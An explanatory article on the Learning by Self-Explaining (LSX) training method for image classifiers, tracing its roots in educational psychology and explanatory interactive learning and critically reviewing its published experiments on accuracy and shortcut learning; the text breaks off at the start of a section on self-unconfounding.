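# Learning by Self-Explaining (Stammer et al.) and models that learn from their own explanations

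## Self-explanation in people and human correction of models, up to 2023

Learning by Self-Explaining (LSX) is a method for training image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed it in *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023). Training uses two models. The *learner* classifies pictures and explains its predictions, and the *critic* attempts the same task with the help of those explanations. Further training then adjusts the learner according to how useful its explanations were. Only the learner is used after training.

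The method aims to improve both the model's predictions and the *faithfulness* of its explanations, meaning how closely they reflect what the model's decision depended on. Either can improve without the other. For example, a classifier may become more accurate while its explanations still highlight the wrong part of the image.

Learning by Self-Explaining (LSX) combines research on students who explain things to themselves with research on how people can correct a model through its explanations. It also has a 2020 forerunner with almost the same name.

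### Self-explanation in human learning

In educational psychology, self-explanation means working out for oneself why new information is true or how it fits with what one already knows. Michelene Chi and four colleagues described its effect in 1989. Eight college students studied three worked examples from a physics textbook and explained what they understood as they went. Worked examples tend to list steps without reasons, which left the students much to explain. The four students who did best on the later test problems averaged 82% correct and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had produced 2.8.

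Because the study had so few students and let them explain as much or as little as they liked, it could not show whether explaining helps or whether better students explain more. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) therefore prompted students to explain in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system, one sentence to a page, and said after each sentence what it meant. Ten others read the passage twice without prompts. A remark counted as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. For example, one student read that the septum divides the heart and that each side pumps blood to a different place, and concluded that the septum keeps the blood on the two sides from mixing, which the passage did not say.

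Scores rose by 32% in the prompted group and by 22% in the other. On the harder questions, which required inference and everyday knowledge, the gains were 22.6% and 12.5%. Differences in the students' general achievement scores did not account for the result, but differences in study time might. The second reading was meant to equalize study time, but the prompted students still took 2 hours 5 minutes on average, against 1 hour 6 minutes for the others.

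Many experiments followed. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis that Bisra and four colleagues first published in 2018, pooling 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports and 5,917 participants. The average effect of prompting was *g* = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65), where *g* is the difference between two groups' mean scores in standard deviations. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (TUM Clearinghouse, 2023), a review for teachers, estimates that an effect of this size means slightly more than 70% of prompted learners did better than the average of the comparison groups. Prompted learners had an advantage of 0.67 over learners who got no additional explanation and 0.35 over learners who were given one. The second figure suggests that producing an explanation helps more than receiving one, but it is based on only six comparisons.

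The meta-analysis does not fully settle whether the benefit comes from explaining or from the extra time it takes. Most of the studies did not report whether one group had worked longer. The average effect was 0.72 in studies where the prompted group had worked longer and 0.41 in the five studies with equal times, but the difference could be due to chance. Bisra also describes an experiment by McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson in which schoolchildren in the comparison group spent the extra time on more mathematics problems and did about as well as the children who explained. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on immediate tests but much more limited evidence for gains in classrooms or after a delay.

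The benefit of self-explanation also depends on what the learner explains, a limit that bears more directly on machines. In a 1995 experiment by Robert Siegler, five-year-olds who explained correct solutions went on to solve substantially more new problems than children who explained their own solutions, which were often wrong. Children who explained their own solutions did no better than those who explained nothing. Kuhn and Katz found in 2009 that explaining one's own predictions could even do harm, apparently because it kept pupils focused on their initial theories. Explaining one's own choices seems to help when the choices are mostly right, or when feedback on them comes first. Explaining also draws attention towards general rules and away from exceptions. A classifier in LSX explains its own predictions, some of them wrong, so the human evidence is a reason to try the method but doesn't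 show that it will work.

### Classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which use many adjustable weights to turn the pixel values of a picture into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures error. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

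This loss does not depend on how the network arrives at its answer. In one widely used photo collection, many pictures of horses carry a source tag in the lower left corner, and a network can lower its loss by detecting the tag instead of the horse. The tag is a *confounder*, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. A model's reliance on a confounder is called a *shortcut*, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

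Test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut if the test pictures contain the same confounder as the training pictures, but an *input attribution* may. This kind of explanation scores each pixel or region by its influence on a prediction, and is usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. One common technique, Grad-CAM, uses the coarse maps in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which marks where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score of a class is to each map, weights the maps by that sensitivity, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

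Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a shortcut of this kind in plant research. They trained a network on 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some from plants exposed to the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. The network separated healthy from infected samples with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). This result was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples showed visible spots.

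Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on large areas of leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for infected ones, even where the leaf had clearly visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the signal was real, but it came from the laboratory set-up and would be missing in a field.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

The remedy was *explanatory interactive learning* (XIL), in which a person gives feedback on a model's explanations as well as its answers. In each round, the model makes a prediction and explains it, and the person checks both. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the right one. XIL is mainly meant for cases where the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. In these cases, the person marks the parts of the input that should not have affected the prediction.

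There are at least two ways to train a model on such a correction. One is to add counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the irrelevant part scrambled and the label unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the class in the training set but was random in the test set. Without correction, the network scored 97% on the training set and 48% on the test set. One counterexample per picture raised the test score to 82%, and three raised it to 85%.

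The other way is to write the correction into the loss, as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had proposed in 2017. In the version for the plant images, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} c_k\, y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_{k} c_k\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy over images *n* and classes *k*, where *y* marks the true class, *ŷ* is the predicted probability, and *c* compensates for one class being rarer than the other. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small. The middle term applies the person's correction. *A* is a mask with the value 1 where a person has marked the image as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the network's output would shift if the activation *h* at position *d* changed slightly. The mask is 0 on the leaf, so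 sensitivity there adds nothing to the loss. On the agar, the square of the sensitivity is added to the loss, and training can reduce this penalty only by making the output less sensitive there. The number *λ*₁ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy on the training labels. Ross and colleagues had taken the derivative with respect to the input pixels; Schramowski and colleagues used the activations of the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does.

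A plant biologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. That one decision was enough to define a mask for every image, and the network was then retrained from the same starting weights. Its new heat maps highlighted only leaf tissue, and for infected samples often the spots. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

The heat maps alone are weak evidence that the correction worked, since Schramowski and colleagues had chosen *λ*₁ by inspecting them. Replacing the background in the test images was a better check. With the average colour of the non-leaf regions as the background, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With the average colour of whole images, the original scored 50%, which is chance level, and the corrected one 82%. So the correction changed what the network depended on, not just how its explanations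 looked. It may not have removed the dependence on the background entirely, because the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, though the artificial backgrounds could themselves have lowered its accuracy. On ordinary colour images, where accuracy started just below 90%, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background.

This kind of correction needs a person who knows which reasons are right, or at least which are wrong, and has time to say so. The beet leaves were an easy case because the confounder lay outside the object and one rule covered every image. When the confounder differs between images, someone has to mark it in each one. Schramowski and colleagues list annotation time among the limits of XIL, along with the unknown number of rounds needed and the fact that even experts do not always know the right reasons. LSX also trains on feedback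 about explanations, but the feedback comes from the critic instead of a person.

### LeaSE, a forerunner from 2020

In December 2020 a different group had already tried out explanations from one model to another. Hosseini and Xie (2020), in *Learning by Self-Explanation, with Application to Neural Architecture Search*, called their method LeaSE and, like the Darmstadt group later, took their cue from students. LeaSE has an *explainer* model and an *audience* model, both of which train for the same classification task. Its purpose is neural architecture search, the automatic choice of a network's layout: which operations it contains and how they connect. The audience has a fixed, standard layout. The explainer's layout, *A*, is what the search adjusts, in four stages:

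1. The explainer trains its weights *E* on its training images, with the layout held fixed.
2. For each of the audience's training images, the method looks for the small change *δ* to the pixels that most alters the explainer's prediction. Pixels with a larger change count as more important, and *δ* serves as the explanation.
3. The audience trains its weights *W* on the images after multiplying each pixel by its importance.
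4. The layout changes so as to lower the error of both models on held-out validation images.

The quantity that the fourth stage minimises is

$$L\big(E^*(A), A, D_e^{\text{val}}\big) + \gamma\, L\big(W^*(\Delta^*(E^*(A))), D_a^{\text{val}}\big)$$

where Δ is the set of all the explanations, the stars mark the results of the earlier stages, and *γ* sets the importance of the audience's error. The nesting shows how the feedback travels. A change of layout changes the explainer's trained weights, hence the explanations, hence what the audience learns from them. Solving each stage fully for every small change of layout would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates each with a single step of gradient descent.

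Hosseini and Xie added LeaSE to three existing search methods, DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS. They compared test errors with and without LeaSE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table lists the errors as percentages. The audience was a 50-layer network for the CIFAR figures and an 18-layer one for ImageNet.

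| Search method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (top-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS (second-order) | 20.58 → 16.39 | 2.76 → 2.52 | 26.7 → 24.7 |
| P-DARTS | 17.49 → 15.13 | 2.50 → 2.44 | 24.4 → 23.8 |
| PC-DARTS | 17.96 → 16.17 | 2.57 → 2.48 | 24.2 → 22.1 |

Every error rate fell, but some of the results are more reliable than others. Most of the baselines come from other groups' papers, and re-running a method does not always reproduce its published error. When Hosseini and Xie re-ran one rival method on CIFAR-10, they got an error of 2.97% instead of the published 2.59%, a difference larger than any of the CIFAR-10 gains in the table. The PC-DARTS result on CIFAR-100 is more reliable because Hosseini and Xie ran the baseline themselves, ten times, and the gain of 1.8 points far exceeds the spread between runs.

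It is less clear whether the explanations produced the gains. Giving the audience's error more weight helped up to a point and then hurt. Using it alone, without the explainer's own error, gave worse layouts than using both (16.08% error against 15.23% on CIFAR-100). These tests show that the audience's feedback matters, but not whether the content of the explanations does. A comparison with an audience that received arbitrary pixel weights instead of explanations would have shown this, but the tests did not include one.

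The central idea of both LeaSE and LSX is to judge an explanation by how well a second model can do the task with it, and to use the result to adjust the first model. The LSX paper does not cite LeaSE. In LeaSE, this feedback shapes only the network's layout, and the final network is then trained from scratch without the second model, whereas in LSX the feedback changes the weights of the model that makes the predictions. Besides pixel scores, LSX also uses explanations in sentences and in *concepts*, which are properties that people can name, such as a blue wing. Hosseini and Xie measured error, network size and the computation needed for the search, while Stammer and colleagues also tested for shortcuts and for the faithfulness of the explanations.

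## The method, as proposed in 2023 and published in 2024

LSX adds a loop to the ordinary training of a classifier. Stammer and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps: Fit, Explain, Reflect and Revise. After Fit, the other three repeat until the learner stops changing or training reaches a set number of rounds, *T*.

### The four steps

Fit is standard training, in which the learner, *f*, lowers its task loss, *l*_B, usually the cross-entropy. In the journal version of the paper, Stammer and colleagues warn that if the learner's predictions are still near random at the end of Fit, its explanations will resemble noise and the critic's feedback on them will be uninformative.

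In the Explain step, the learner explains its decisions on a *critic set*, the examples whose explanations the critic will judge. LSX does not prescribe an explanation technique. The critic set can be part of the learner's training data or a separate set not used in the Fit step. If the critic set has labels, the learner can explain the correct class instead of the one it predicted. For a handwritten 7 that the learner mistakes for a 1, such an explanation shows which pixels count towards 7.

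The most distinctive step is Reflect, in which the critic, *c*, uses the explanations to attempt the task, and its success measures their quality. In 2022, Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps a student model imitate a teacher model. Other groups had trained one model to pick out part of an input and a second to classify from that part. In those systems the second model gives the final answer, whereas in LSX the learner classifies on its own and the critic only supplies feedback.

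In the Revise step, the learner trains on a joint loss:

$$L = l_B + \lambda\, l_{\text{expl}}$$

The second term, *l*_expl, turns the critic's feedback into a number that training can lower, and *λ* sets its weight. The scheme also allows other forms of revision, such as extra training examples or a separate store of past feedback, but all three published versions add a term to the loss.

The learner keeps its original task loss, *l*_B, because good explanations do not guarantee good predictions. Suppose the explanations are heat maps made from gradients. Adding a constant to the network's score for "7" does not change the score's sensitivity to any pixel, so every heat map stays the same. With a large enough constant, the network will answer "7" to every picture, but only *l*_B will rise, because the critic will receive the same explanations as before.

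### A convolutional network and its twin

The first version trains a small convolutional network on handwritten digits or chest X-rays. The network has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and two fully connected layers. Its explanation of a picture *x* with the correct class *y* is

$$e = x \cdot \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *f_y* is the network's output for class *y*. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. A pixel with the value 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 0.4, and a pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever its gradient. The explanation therefore contains the picture itself, reweighted by sensitivity, and the critic receives no other input. It also contains a trace of the correct answer, since *y* goes into the calculation, which opens the way to label leakage.

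The critic is a second network with the same architecture and its own weights. Each round, it starts from fresh random weights and makes one pass through the explanations of the critic set, learning to predict the class from each. The feedback is its cross-entropy loss, averaged over that pass. This average is low only if an untrained network can learn the classes from the explanations quickly. Stammer and colleagues found that the critic had to start afresh each time, but they do not explain why. One plausible reason is that a critic kept from an earlier round would already have adapted to the old explanations, which would make its loss a poorer measure of the new ones.

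For this version the joint loss becomes

$$L = l_{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, l_{CE}\big(c(e), y\big)$$

The first term is the learner's error on the picture, and the second is the critic's error on the explanation. Lowering the second term changes the learner because the explanation *e* depends on the learner's weights. Training works backwards from the critic's error to the pixels of the explanation, and from there to the weights that produced them. The explanation is already a derivative, so this step differentiates it again to find how a small change in each weight would alter the network's sensitivity to each pixel.

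Stammer and colleagues set *λ* to 100 or more to keep the learner from focusing on its predictions. At *λ* = 100, lowering the critic's loss by 0.01 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the learner's own loss by 1. For most of the loop, this pushes the learner toward explanations the critic can classify much more strongly than a typical auxiliary loss weight would.

A last step shifts the emphasis back to accuracy. Once the rounds are over, the learner explains every training picture, and the method stores these explanations as *E*\*. The learner then trains on

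$$L = l_B + \lambda_{ft}\, l_{ft}(E', E^*)$$

where *E*′ stands for its current explanations and *l_ft* is the mean squared difference between the two sets. The learner can go on improving its predictions, but it pays a penalty if its explanations drift from the stored ones. The 2023 preprint is inconsistent about this step. Its main text describes a final round with the critic's loss applied to the whole training set, and its appendix describes the penalty on drift. The appendix of the journal version has the penalty.

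### Rules as explanations

A heat map shows where the evidence is in a picture but not what it is. The second version replaces heat maps with logical rules about concepts, such as "contains a large cube". It is *neuro-symbolic*, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic. Stammer and colleagues applied it to CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, and to CUB-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of bird.

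The learner has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder, which is trained beforehand, turns the picture into a table *z* with a row for each object and a column for each attribute, such as a colour, shape or size. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the encoder detects that attribute in that object. The predictor then chooses the class from the table. LSX changes only the predictor, so it cannot correct the encoder's errors, such as mistaking a cube for a cylinder.

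To explain a prediction, the method scores each entry of the table with a technique called integrated gradients:

$$e_z = (z-\bar z)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(\tilde z)}{\partial \tilde z}\bigg|_{\tilde z=\bar z+\alpha(z-\bar z)}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline *z̄* is a table of zeros, in which no attribute is present. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real table. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the result is multiplied by each entry's distance from zero. A threshold then converts the scores into ones and zeros, marking each attribute as important or unimportant.

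The method turns the important attributes into candidate rules, one for each combination. Suppose that green and cubical matter for one object and red for another. These three attributes give seven combinations: each alone, the three pairs, and all three together. One candidate is "a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a green cube", and another is "a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a green object and a red object". A rule doesn't restrict attributes it omits, so "a green object" may have any shape. The method pools the candidates from all critic-set pictures of a class and removes duplicates. It also limits the length of rules to keep the number of candidates manageable.

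The critic here is a forward reasoner, a program by Shindo and colleagues that calculates how probable it is that a logical statement holds in a picture. It evaluates every candidate rule for class *k* twice, once on pictures of that class and once on pictures of all the others. The score of the rule is the difference:

$$\rho^k = \rho^{k+} - \rho^{k-}$$

If one used the rule alone to detect the class, *ρ*^{k+} would correspond to its hit rate and *ρ*^{k−} to its false-alarm rate. The score therefore tests how useful the rule is for the task, although the critic does not learn to classify. The table works through one ranking, with invented numbers, for the CLEVR-Hans3 class defined by the presence of a large cube and a large cylinder.

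| Candidate rule for class 1 | Holds within class 1 | Holds in other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large cube | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| A large cube and a large cylinder | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| A large grey cube and a large cylinder | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The rule with the grey cube wins, even though colour is not part of the class definition. All large cubes in class 1 are grey in the training pictures of CLEVR-Hans3, so the rule holds almost as often within the class with the extra condition, which also removes a few false alarms outside it. The margin is so small that the order could reverse if the encoder were slightly less certain about what counts as grey. The choice of pictures for the critic set can also matter as much as the scoring. If the set had cubes of every colour and the grey-cube rule held in only 0.12 of class 1, its score would fall to 0.11, and the correct rule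 would win with 0.88.

The critic can rank only the rules that the learner proposes. A learner that relied on grey alone would not propose a rule about cubes and cylinders. If the learner relies on colour, size and shape together, the correct rule is among the candidates, because the method includes every smaller combination of these properties.

Making rules out of scores breaks the chain of derivatives, so the critic's feedback cannot flow back through the explanations as it does in the convolutional version. Instead, the method picks the highest-scoring rule for each class and translates it back into a table of ones and zeros, *e*′_max, which serves as a target. The explanation term is the mean squared difference between this target and the learner's attribution scores:

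$$l_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{O \times A}\sum_{q=1}^{O\times A}\big(e_{z,q} - e'_{\max,q}\big)^2$$

*O* is the number of objects in the table and *A* the number of attributes. The loop runs only once (*T* = 1). Every picture of a class gets the same target, which suits CLEVR-Hans3, where one rule defines each class. It would work less well for a class whose members had little in common, since a single rule could not cover them all.

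### Written explanations and a simulated critic

The third version, which first appears in the journal paper, answers questions about pictures. Its learner is MAGMA, a vision-language model that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. MAGMA joins a language model to an image encoder, and LSX trains only small added modules called adapters. The task loss is the cross-entropy of the words in the correct answer.

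The method obtains explanations by giving the model a picture, a question and the answer, followed by a prompt that elicits a reason. It samples five explanations at each of five temperatures from 0.01 to 0.9, for a total of 25 per example. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0.01 it nearly always picks its most probable next word, and at 0.9 its wording varies more.

In the main text of the journal version, Stammer and colleagues describe the critic as a pretrained model that draws on its existing knowledge, but in the appendix they state that they simulated it. They did not use a language model to judge the explanations, and instead scored each one by comparing it with explanations that people had written for the same data set, VQA-X. They used ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and counted an explanation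 as good if it scored at least 0.7.

This measure compares wording, so it can pass a wrong explanation and fail a right one. Suppose a person has explained an answer about surfing with "the man is holding a surfboard". If the model's explanation is "the man is holding a sandwich", it shares five of the six words in order, scores 0.83 and passes. "He has a board for riding waves" gives the right reason but fails because it shares only the word "a".

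This third version therefore involves some human feedback. People wrote the explanations in advance and never saw the model's output, but their text determines what the model learns to imitate. In this respect it is closer to XIL than to the other two versions. The sampling and scoring follow ILLUME, which Manuel Brack and colleagues designed to improve vision-language models through human interaction. This version also departs from LSX's definition of a useful explanation, because the critic never attempts the task. Word overlap measures how closely an explanation resembles a person's, not whether it would help anyone answer the question.

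For revision, the method keeps the explanations that pass the threshold and trains the model to produce them along with the correct answers:

$$L = l_B + l_{\text{expl}}$$

Here *l*_expl is the model's loss on the words of the selected explanations. The loop runs for eight rounds and uses the whole training set as the critic set.

### From a paradigm to a workflow

In September 2023, Stammer and four co-authors presented LSX as a "novel learning paradigm". Their preprint contained the convolutional and neuro-symbolic versions, and described LSX as a general approach that one could add to any learner, for any kind of data or task. The main text also compared LSX with theories of causal explanation and with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Fit would correspond to the fast system, and the other three steps to the slow one.

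The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2024, with Brack as a sixth author. The published abstract announces three versions of LSX and narrows the claim, calling it a "novel workflow in the context of image classification". The range of examples grew, however, to include answering questions about pictures, which goes beyond image classification. The authors moved the comparison with fast and slow thinking to the appendix, where they added that LSX is still far from such models of human cognition. They also added a discussion of limitations and advised engineers to develop and assess each version for its particular use.

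The stated aim stayed much the same: to improve a model by having it evaluate its own explanations, and to give users explanations they can inspect and correct. Stammer and colleagues explain why this should improve predictions by interpreting LSX as a form of *regularization*, an extra constraint in training that steers a model away from solutions that fit the training data but do poorly on new data. Many settings of a network's weights may give the same low task loss, and the explanation term favours those whose explanations are useful to the critic. Earlier work on XIL had found that human feedback on explanations can act as a regularizer, and Stammer and colleagues argue that the critic's feedback plays a similar role, guiding the learner towards features that matter for the task.

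They offer this as a hypothesis and support it with their experiments and the parallel with XIL, not with a mathematical argument. In XIL, a person can reject a feature as irrelevant however well it predicts the class in the training data. A critic given only the task has no such basis for rejecting it, which weakens the parallel. A grey patch that reliably indicates the class could make an explanation easier to classify, just as the grey cube raised the score of the wrong rule.

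In 2023, Stammer and colleagues wrote that LSX does not remove the need for human interaction, and suggested that a model could first go through the loop and then receive human feedback. The journal version adds that nothing guarantees that the explanations will agree with human knowledge or requirements, so people still have to check them and, where necessary, correct the model. LSX makes this easier because it already includes a way to obtain explanations and a way to train on feedback about them, so a person's corrections can take the place of the critic's. Stammer and colleagues expected a first round of self-explaining to reduce human work, but none of their experiments measured this.

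## What the experiments showed about accuracy and shortcuts

Stammer and colleagues compared each version of LSX with the same model after ordinary training. LSX raised accuracy by one to three percentage points on average. It weakened the effect of two confounders but did harm with a third.

### Data sets and design

The tests on image classification used six data sets.

| Data set | Pictures | Full training set | Version of LSX |
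|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | Convolutional |
| ChestMNIST | Chest X-rays, normal or abnormal | 78,000 | Convolutional |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Computer-generated scenes in three classes | 9,000 | Neuro-symbolic |
| CUB-10 | Ten kinds of bird | 300 | Neuro-symbolic |
| DecoyMNIST | Digits with a grey patch in one corner | 60,000 | Convolutional |
| ColorMNIST | Coloured digits | 60,000 | Convolutional |

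Each bird picture comes with a list of properties, such as wing colour. In an earlier version of the data, all pictures of a species had the same list, so Stammer and colleagues added random noise to make the task more realistic. With the threshold they chose, the noise removes no properties from a list and has a one-in-four chance of adding each absent one.

The ordinary models trained for the same number of steps as the LSX models, and on the learner's and critic's pictures combined, so LSX had no advantage in the amount of data. The results below are means over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations after the ±.

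LSX took far more computing time than ordinary training for the same number of steps. In the convolutional version, one batch of pictures took about 0.71 seconds to go through Explain, Reflect and Revise, against 0.003 seconds in ordinary training, which makes LSX more than 200 times slower. Stammer and colleagues point out that ordinary training runs on highly optimized code and that they could speed up their own, but they still regard training the critic inside the learner's training as a major limitation. The experiments also don't show whether the same computing time would bring larger gains if used differently, for example to train several ordinary networks and average their predictions.

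### Accuracy

The table gives accuracy on held-out test pictures, in percent.

| Data set | Training pictures | Ordinary training | LSX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 81.46 ± 0.31 | 81.80 ± 0.13 | +0.34 |
| | 1,200 | 89.83 ± 0.20 | 91.59 ± 0.91 | +1.76 |
| | 3,000 | 93.83 ± 0.08 | 94.31 ± 0.43 | +0.48 |
| | 60,000 | 98.70 ± 0.10 | 98.03 ± 0.20 | −0.67 |
| ChestMNIST | 1,600 | 58.68 ± 0.15 | 61.16 ± 0.54 | +2.48 |
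| | 4,000 | 58.49 ± 0.31 | 61.77 ± 0.75 | +3.28 |
| | 78,000 | 60.86 ± 0.08 | 63.41 ± 1.30 | +2.55 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 180 | 91.40 ± 1.80 | 94.51 ± 1.94 | +3.11 |
| | 450 | 96.81 ± 0.94 | 97.34 ± 0.44 | +0.53 |
| | 9,000 | 99.00 ± 0.28 | 99.08 ± 0.17 | +0.08 |
| CUB-10 | 30 | 66.02 ± 1.78 | 63.82 ± 3.96 | −2.20 |
| | 100 | 83.57 ± 1.67 | 84.49 ± 1.18 | +0.92 |
| | 150 | 87.14 ± 0.40 | 93.05 ± 1.72 | +5.91 |
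| | 300 | 93.13 ± 0.40 | 96.33 ± 0.31 | +3.20 |

The main experiment used three training-set sizes for each data set. The average accuracy gain was 2.07 points at the smallest size, 2.55 at the middle one and 1.29 on the full sets. Stammer and colleagues conclude that LSX improves accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. But the gains shrink with more data on only two of the four data sets, MNIST and CLEVR-Hans3. They stay about the same on ChestMNIST, and are larger with 150 or 300 bird pictures than with 100. Without the bird data, the average gain at the middle size falls from 2.55 to 1.43 points.

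Later tests used only 300 digit images and 30 bird images to see what happens with very little data. LSX made hardly any difference on the digits and may have made results worse on the birds, but results varied too much between runs to be sure. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with so few images, the critic can select a bad rule and pass it on to the learner. On both MNIST and the birds, LSX helped most at intermediate dataset sizes. A plausible reason is that the learner needs enough data to produce meaningful explanations, but the extra constraint is less useful when data is plentiful. On the full MNIST set, LSX raised the error rate from 1.30% to 1.97%, or about 50% more errors.

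The gains were most consistent on ChestMNIST, at least 2.5 points at every size, but the classifier was poor with or without LSX. In the 2023 version of the paper, Stammer and colleagues describe their measure as balanced accuracy, on which guessing between two classes scores 50%. The small network never scored far above that, and a gain on such a weak model may not carry over to a strong one. The largest gain, on the birds, may partly reflect how Stammer and colleagues made the data. The noise never removes a true property, so a rule made of a species' true properties still holds in every picture of that species. This suits a critic that looks for one rule per class.

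Stammer and colleagues also replaced the critic with one that guessed at random, to test whether the content of the feedback matters. The experiments on LeaSE had left this unclear. With 3,000 digits, accuracy was 93.06% with the random critic, 94.31% with the real critic and 93.83% with ordinary training. They describe this as a return to the model's basic performance, and report the same for 150 bird pictures. But on the digits, random feedback was slightly worse than ordinary training, by more than the spread between runs. So the gain from LSX depends on informative feedback and is not just a side effect of the longer procedure.

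The evidence from visual question answering is weaker. The pretrained vision-language model answered 80.66% of questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 85.05% and LSX to 85.73%, but each figure comes from a single run because training such a large model takes a lot of compute. LSX also had more information to learn from, since its simulated critic relied on explanations that people had written, while the ordinary model trained only on questions and answers. The extra 0.68 points may therefore come from the human explanations rather than from self-explaining. Stammer and colleagues call these results preliminary.

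### Tests with confounders

In DecoyMNIST, the shade of the grey patch indicates the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. The colour of the digit works the same way in ColorMNIST, where all nines, for example, are purple in training but can be any colour in the test. The confounders in CLEVR-Hans3 include the grey of the large cubes in class 1. The earlier accuracy test on CLEVR-Hans3 used held-out pictures with the same confounders, whereas the shortcut test used pictures without them.

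In the first of two conditions, all pictures available in training had the confounder. In the second, some clean pictures were also available, in which the confounder did not indicate the class. For LSX these formed the critic set, and for ordinary training they were added to the other training pictures.

| Data set | Clean pictures available | Ordinary training | LSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | No | 63.52 ± 1.39 | 78.99 ± 2.71 |
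| | Yes | 86.88 ± 0.68 | 88.43 ± 2.34 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | No | 85.96 ± 4.20 | 90.90 ± 4.38 |
| | Yes | 91.23 ± 1.20 | 95.64 ± 2.21 |
| ColorMNIST | No | 59.34 ± 0.49 | 57.62 ± 0.49 |
| | Yes | 87.24 ± 1.52 | 46.01 ± 3.21 |

The most striking result is LSX's gain of 15 points on DecoyMNIST without any clean pictures, which is far larger than the spread between runs. On CLEVR-Hans3, also without clean pictures, the gain was 5 points, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain it. With clean pictures, the evidence for LSX is stronger on CLEVR-Hans3 than on DecoyMNIST, where the gain of 1.55 points is smaller than the spread between runs.

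Clean pictures helped more than LSX did on DecoyMNIST. Adding 1,024 of them to about 60,000 confounded ones raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 23 points, to 86.88%, compared with 78.99% for LSX without them. On CLEVR-Hans3, ordinary training with 150 clean pictures did about as well as LSX with none. Collecting a few clean examples is therefore the better first step when it is possible. LSX is of most interest when nobody knows what the confounder is or can find examples without it.

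The clean pictures came from the test sets, and Stammer and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these pictures when calculating test accuracy. The introduction to their public code, *Repository for Learning by Self-Explaining*, does not clarify this, and says the code might be buggy. Including the pictures would have only a modest effect on DecoyMNIST. Even if all 1,024 stayed among the 10,000 test pictures and the ordinary network got every one right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 85.4%, still well above that of LSX without clean data.

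Stammer and colleagues added ColorMNIST to the journal version to look for the method's limits, and it gave the opposite result. LSX lowered accuracy slightly without clean pictures and by 41 points with them. They attribute this to the type of explanation. A pixel of a purple nine may matter because of its colour or because of its position in the shape. A network that relies on colour can therefore produce nearly the same pixel map as one that relies on shape, so the critic cannot favour one over the other. They expect concept-based explanations to solve the problem but did not test this.

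This explains why LSX failed to help, but it explains the size of the drop less well. Part of the drop probably comes from the experiment's design, because the ordinarily trained model learned directly from the labels of the clean pictures, while the LSX learner received only the critic's feedback on those pictures. If that feedback were useless, LSX should have scored about 59.34%, the same as ordinary training without clean pictures. It scored 13 points lower, so the feedback seems to have misled the learner.

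### Why a critic would reject a confounder

Stammer and colleagues call the improvement that occurs without clean pictures "self-unconfounding". This improvement is hard to explain because a confounder present in all the pictures helps the critic with its task.

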